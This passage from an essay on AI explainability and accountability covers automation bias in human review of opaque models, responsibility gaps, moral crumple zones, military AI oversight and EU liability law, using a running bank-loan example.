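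Premise 4 is therefore too broad. The hospital does not wrong its patient by using a well-tested model that it cannot explain, but the bank wrongs its applicant if it gives her nothing she could use to find a mistake, challenge a rule or do better next time. To do these things, she usually needs a faithful account of which facts affected the decision.

### Accurate advice and worse decisions

The choice between the two cancer models assumed that the hospital's decisions would be as accurate as the model it buys. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, objects that a person usually makes the decision with the model's advice, and that accurate but opaque advice can fail to improve those decisions or even make them worse.

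In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters given a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those given one with 75% accuracy. The recruiters with the better system spent less time on the task and clicked on less of the material, so they had apparently stopped checking.

People can also ignore good advice. Buijsman cites a 2023 study in which people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55.5% of the time without an AI and 53.9% with one that was 86% accurate. He attributes this to people keeping their first answer in 72% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. That can't be the whole explanation, because their accuracy should have risen to about 64% if they had followed the AI at random in the other 28% and its mistakes had been unrelated to theirs. Either they followed it in the wrong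 cases or it did worse than 86% on the reviews they saw.

These results are a good reply to anyone who thinks a model's accuracy settles the matter. They are a weaker argument for explanations, since Buijsman acknowledges that today's explanations have mostly failed to help reviewers. He expects better ones to help, and cites a few studies in which explanations made an answer easier to check. He also accepts that if people still get better results with an opaque system, an argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. The hospital should therefore test its doctors and the model together, as the Swedish breast screening trial did.

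Meanwhile he would keep black boxes away from the final decision, so that a person can explain the decision without referring to a black box. One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which tests to run, and doctors make the diagnosis from the results. A health insurer's software pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI advice. Former employees described nearly the reverse at Cigna.

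Our bank could copy the insurer. If the model approves 240 of the day's 400 applications, the officer has 160 left, which is a full day's work at three minutes each. He decides them without seeing a score and explains his reasons to each applicant he refuses. He would otherwise know that the model had approved none of the files on his desk, so the bank should mix in some that the model would have approved.

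Buijsman thinks this satisfies the critics of black boxes, but it could hide what happened to the Finnish applicant. Suppose the model automatically approves women and sends men with the same finances to a strict officer. The officer could explain a refusal honestly without mentioning sex, because he did not consider it. But a man he refused would have got the loan if he had been a woman. The bank must therefore also test which applicants the model approves without a human decision.

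### Explanations that discourage appeals

Explanations can also change what the affected person does next, and not always to her benefit. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about a 2026 study with Trinity College Dublin, describes an experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third group got no explanation. They answered on seven-point scales:

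| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to a feeling of being respected, and present the findings as useful to courts that want people to accept AI-assisted rulings as legitimate.

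Whether the effect is good for the person who lost depends on whether the ruling was right, and the press release gives no information about that. Suppose that 100 people lose their cases and 20 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 60% of them appeal. With explanations 45% do, whether the ruling was right or wrong:

| | Appeals without explanations | Appeals with explanations |
|---|---|---|
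| 80 correct rulings | 48 | 36 |
| 20 wrong rulings | 12 | 9 |

Twelve people avoid the cost of a hopeless appeal, but three others accept a ruling they could have overturned. A court that wanted fewer appeals would count all 15 as successes. An explanation serves litigants only if those with good grounds are at least as likely to appeal as they would be without it.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons to let people contest a ruling: it corrects errors, and it respects them as people whose view of the case matters. The Irish study measured whether participants felt respected. The experiment with the meal recommendation program suggests that an explanation can produce that feeling even if it is false or empty. Babic and colleagues think that giving someone reasons can show her respect even when it changes nothing. But they warn that a justification can be an "opiate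 for the masses" that placates people and suppresses criticism. A false explanation has this effect when it stops someone from appealing, even if it makes her feel that the court has treated her well.

Researchers could test for this by giving people a mix of sound and mistaken rulings and checking whether explanations reduce appeals only against the sound ones. They would also need to study real litigants, who have more to lose than people imagining a case. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of such tools, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases went through them.

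## Who answers for a decision nobody can explain

Suppose the refused applicant appeals, and the bank accepts that it should have lent to her. By then she has borrowed elsewhere at a rate that will cost her £900 more. She may want the bank to tell her how the mistake happened, to admit that somebody did wrong, and to pay her the £900. Premise 5 is that without a faithful explanation of the model's output, nobody is answerable for the decision.

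These three demands are separate, though people often call them all "accountability". Telling her how the mistake happened concerns answerability, and the £900 concerns liability. The admission concerns *blame*, the resentment or reproach that someone deserves for doing wrong, whether or not anyone asks him to explain or pay. If a delivery driver carelessly dents a parked car, his employer usually has to pay even if its managers did nothing wrong.

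Suppose a software company developed the bank's model, the bank runs it, and the officer confirms its refusals:

| | Can answer for | Deserves blame if | Has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Why he confirmed the refusal | He had time to read the file and did not | Rarely, since his employer normally pays for his mistakes at work |
| Bank | Why it uses this model and reviews its outputs this way | It never tested the model, or gave him 72 seconds per file | The applicant, if the refusal broke the law |
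| Developer | How it built and tested the model | It hid a fault or claimed an accuracy it had not measured | The bank, if their contract says so |

All of them can answer without knowing how the model arrived at 0.20. The officer can truthfully say that he pressed "confirm" because he saw that 0.20 was below 0.50, even though that is a poor reason. The bank can describe the tests it ran before it started using the model. Premise 5 is therefore false as it stands. A more plausible version is that perhaps nobody deserves blame for acting on an output that nobody could have understood.

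### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows the relevant facts (knowledge) and can freely choose between alternatives (control). With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the user through the operating instructions. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down his house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

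Matthias thinks machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. A machine that learns by trial and error is also bound to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for everything they do, and he calls this a *responsibility gap*.

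The gap is smaller for our bank. Credit models usually stop learning before a lender uses them, so the bank can test a fixed model, move the pass mark or switch the model off. It doesn't know which outputs are wrong, but if 8 of 400 are wrong each day, it can expect about 2,000 wrong outputs in a year of 250 working days. An organisation that foresees 2,000 mistakes and goes ahead is responsible for that choice, even if it could not have foreseen any particular mistake.

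Matthias partly anticipates this objection. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. That excuse seldom applies to lending, because the bank could have used an interpretable model or let its loan officers decide.

*From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) makes a better argument that the responsibility gap exists. Many people at several companies may have contributed to a system, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen the harm. Developers often cannot test for bias against gay applicants, for example, because they have no data on sexual orientation. An organisation may also have bought the least biased system anyone could build, which still treats a few people unfairly. In that case the organisation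 did nothing wrong by using it.

The last point is right, but it also makes the gap less troubling. If the bank chose and tested its model well and corrected mistakes promptly, nobody deserves blame for the applicant's loss. Matthias says the same of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, where society bears the loss. The bank could still pay the applicant the £900, since it profits from the model and she does not.

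Baum and colleagues think payment would not be enough. They compare a woman rejected by a biased hiring system with a woman harmed by a natural disaster. Nobody can be blamed for the disaster, but people built and used the hiring system, so the rejected woman should be able to demand an apology from someone. They also argue that people decide more carefully when they can be blamed. Both are good reasons to make sure somebody is responsible, but they don't show that anyone already is.

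Blame is also only part of what people mean by a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm in advance. Even if nobody is culpable for a particular refusal, a bank can test its model beforehand and publish the results.

### Giving the reviewer reasons

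Baum and colleagues propose to close the gap by giving the system's reasons to a person who makes the final decision. Their example is Herbert, a personnel manager whose software recommends rejecting April because she is a Black woman. A trustworthy body has certified the software, so Herbert reasonably believes it is fair. If he follows the recommendation without seeing its reasons, he knows he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. He is like someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour. That person is responsible for flicking the switch but not for the death.

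Herbert is in a worse position if he disagrees with the software. Suppose he ranks April among the three best candidates and the software doesn't. The software may be biased, or its ranking may reflect a real tendency for people with her combination of qualifications to leave soon for better jobs. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so any choice he makes is arbitrary. And if he used the software only when its ranking matched his own, there would be little point in having it.

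Baum and colleagues therefore want the software to provide *reason explanations*. These show Herbert which facts counted for or against April, how much each counted, and whether one fact cancelled another. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Herbert might learn from a counterfactual explanation that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. But he would not know whether the software treated the bribe as evidence of bad character or only as a reason to ignore her degree, and he might accept only one of these reasons.

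A neural network doesn't store reasons in this form. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler system, as LIME does, that gives much the same recommendations in similar cases, and taking the reasons from the simpler system.

The proposal therefore depends on premise 1. Suppose the software marks April down for her postcode, which is a proxy for her race, but the simpler system gives her lack of experience as the reason. Herbert checks her experience, finds it a little thin and rejects her. He understands the reason he weighed, but he doesn't know that he is discriminating. By Baum and colleagues' condition, he isn't responsible for the discrimination, although anyone who reads the file will think he knew why the software marked her down.

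Baum and colleagues require the explanation to cite information that contributed to the recommendation. Herbert cannot check this by reading the explanation, but his employer could check it by changing April's postcode and running the software again. His employer therefore has to answer for whether the reasons Herbert received were true, though Herbert can answer for how he weighed them.

A reviewer can also resolve some disagreements with the system without an explanation. Baum and colleagues concede that he might compare his track record with the system's, but they note that the two records may be equally good or hard to establish. Even so, if the loan officer knew which kinds of file the model usually gets wrong, he would have a sensible basis for choosing between its answer and his own.

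### Blame for the nearest person

Baum and colleagues favor having a person in the loop partly because that person is an "easily detectable and plausible candidate" for responsibility. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, thinks this is what makes the person's position dangerous. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures and protect the technology's reputation.

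Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct reading of the water level. An indirect reading misled the operators, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later a headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. But managers had known for weeks that a pipe involved in the accident kept clogging, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

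In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose until the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already begun to replace that type of sensor on other planes.

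Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the woman, and the company had disabled the car's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, which had reached a settlement with members of the victim's family soon after the crash. The driver, who police said had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

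The driver deserved some blame if she was watching television. Elish objects to how much blame she got, because Uber had asked her to watch a system that rarely needs help and take over at the last moment, a job people are known to do badly.

Elish's cases show that blame can fall on the nearest person, but not how often it does, since she chose them to illustrate the idea. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after its operators typed commands too quickly. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests two explanations: the operators could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

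A mistaken loan refusal is unlikely to make the news, but the bank could still blame the officer who confirmed it. The record shows that he pressed "confirm" with an explanation in front of him, but not that he had 72 seconds or that the explanation was false. If the bank records its officers' clicks, it should also record how much time they had and how often test reruns contradicted the explanations they read.

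### Proof before use

Green (2021) makes a related argument about government, based on 41 policies that require people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that staff be able to overrule it, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green finds that people usually cannot do the oversight that the policies describe, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable without fixing them. The agency and the company that sold it the software can then shift the blame to the caseworker who approved the output.

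Human reviewers can sometimes catch a black-box system's errors, as child-protection staff in Allegheny County did with some wrong scores. But those staff had information of their own, and many policies require human oversight without checking whether reviewers have anything similar.

Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. Green would still allow human review, but he wouldn't let agencies assume that it works.

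Requiring an agency to defend its decision to use a system fits the evidence on reviewers better than asking staff by law to remain aware of automation bias. It also makes the agency answerable without requiring an explanation of every output. Under this requirement, South Africa's grant agency would have had to show in advance that a bank deposit was good evidence of income.

However, the proposal can delay systems that would reduce errors. Suppose caseworkers get 10% of 100,000 claims wrong each year, but would get only 7% wrong with an algorithm. A year spent gathering evidence and holding hearings would then result in 3,000 additional wrong decisions. Agencies could prevent some of these by introducing the system in a few randomly chosen offices, which would also produce the evidence Green asks for.

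Public approval is a weaker safeguard than evidence. Voters may approve a harsh system for checking welfare claims if few of them expect to make one, so a majority's consent cannot replace the legal rights of the people affected. An agency that wants the software may also design tests that it will pass. Independent testers would help, but they would have to repeat the tests whenever the model, the workload or the applicants changed.

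Our bank has no voters to consult, but a financial regulator could still require it to test its officers before relying on them as a safeguard. The bank would have to show that they catch planted errors while working at its normal pace.

### Military decisions

In war the harm can be irreversible, and the affected person may never have a chance to appeal. Baum and colleagues would accept a responsibility gap for driverless cars if the cars proved much safer than human drivers, but not for autonomous weapons, because they think the stakes are too high. Kovite hoped that explanations would let commanders question an algorithm better than they can question a soldier.

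The philosopher Nathan Wood argued in 2024 against expecting too much of explainable AI in the military, though he did not object to its use. He pointed out that many autonomous weapons use no AI, and many others use AI simple enough to explain easily. When a system is opaque, he argued, explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair it. The people who use it in combat need to learn how to work with it and when it fails, and an explanation may make them trust it too readily.

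His doubts about users are consistent with most of the experiments on reviewers, though few of those reviewers had to decide under fire. But investigators who examine an attack afterwards are more like his engineers. They need to know whether the system confused a sickle with a rifle, or had the wrong building, so that they can prevent a similar attack. An explanation is still useful to them days or weeks later.

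A commander can also answer for an attack without knowing how the system chose its target. Suppose tests have shown that one in ten of the people a system identifies as fighters is a civilian. If he approves 50 attacks, each on one person and based only on the system's identification, he should expect to kill about five civilians. He has to explain why he accepted that risk and what else he checked, if anything. If nobody ran the tests, the people who put the system into service have to answer for that.

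Criminal blame is harder to establish. A conviction for a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, so a commander who honestly relied on a false identification may have committed no crime. This problem is older than AI. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime. Since 1907, treaty law has required states to pay compensation when their forces violate the laws of war, whether or not anyone is convicted.

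Both kinds of accountability require someone outside the armed forces to find out what happened. In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks (2025) argues that this is becoming harder in the United States. National security decisions are already a black box to the public because the government classifies them. When officials use AI they cannot understand, they put a second black box inside the first. In an article for the website Just Security, she gives the example of Defense Department software that searches thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and possible targets.

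The loan applicant can ask a court to examine a trade secret and decide how much of it she may see. The family of someone killed in a secret operation will seldom get a court to examine the government's secrets. According to Deeks, American courts largely defer to the government on national security, and Congress lacks the staff and expertise to supervise it closely.

Deeks proposes several checks. Congress could regulate high-risk national security AI with a law modelled on the one for covert action, or at least require reports on how agencies use it. It could also create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Government lawyers could help decide whether an agency should use an algorithm at all, and what data it should avoid. She also hopes US allies and technology companies will apply pressure, because the government needs their cooperation and they know something about its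 tools.

The permanent staff would probably help most, since reports are of little use to people who can't judge them. Companies are a less reliable check when they want to sell the government more software, and allies may be using the same systems. Even without an explanation of every target, these bodies could usefully ask for error rates, the conditions under which the agency measured them, and the number of recommendations that officers rejected.

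### Paying without explaining

Courts have long made people pay for harm that nobody could fully explain. The usual difficulty with a black box is that the person who has to prove the case doesn't have the evidence.

An article on Mondaq describes the problem in Nigeria, where the person who brings a claim normally has to prove it. A customer whose bank's app refuses her a loan in under 30 seconds doesn't know what data the model used, how it weighted them or whether anyone looked at the result, and she may not even know that a model was involved. In a 2021 study of 22 Nigerian commercial banks, only four disclosed automated decisions in their privacy notices. The article argues that Nigerian courts already have ways to help her. The burden of producing evidence can move to the other side during a case, and a judge may infer that evidence a party withholds would have counted against it.

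The European Union has written a similar idea into law. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product must pay for certain kinds of harm even if it was not at fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

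The directive also makes it easier to bring claims over black-box systems. A court must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the causal link is likely. According to the preamble, the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption by explaining the system, which gives it a reason to build systems it can explain.

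Suppose a hospital's software misses a woman's cancer. The mistake doesn't prove that the software is defective, because software that finds 90 of every 100 cancers misses 10 even when it works as intended. But if the manufacturer advertised 90 and records show that it finds only 70 in women of her age, she has good evidence that a defect is likely. She can win a case against the manufacturer without learning why the software missed her tumour.

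The directive also narrows Matthias's gap. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective, and the preamble says that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer can generally still avoid liability by proving that nobody, not just its own engineers, could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

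None of this helps the loan applicant recover her £900. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination on its own. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped her more. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If she proved that the bank had broken a relevant duty, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the model's output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

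She can still rely on older law. The GDPR lets her claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, unless the bank proves that it was in no way responsible. Regulators can also punish a breach without explaining any single output, as the Dutch authority did when it fined Uber. But a mistaken refusal is not in itself a breach, so the bank probably owes her nothing if it told her everything it had to and reviewed her case properly.

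Discrimination law offers another way to move the burden of proof. In 1989 the EU's highest court ruled on a case about the Danish company Danfoss, where men earned almost 7% more than women on average and employees could not see how the company set individual pay. The court held that when a pay system is that opaque, evidence of a difference in average pay is enough to require the employer to prove that it does not discriminate. EU law now has a similar rule for sex and race discrimination in services such as loans.

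But the applicant would need figures for a large group of borrowers, and she knows only the decision on her own application. In 2012 the same court held that a rejected job applicant who suspected discrimination had no right to information about the person the employer hired, although an employer's refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence against it. A regulator or consumer organisation is therefore more likely to be able to bring such a case than a single borrower is.
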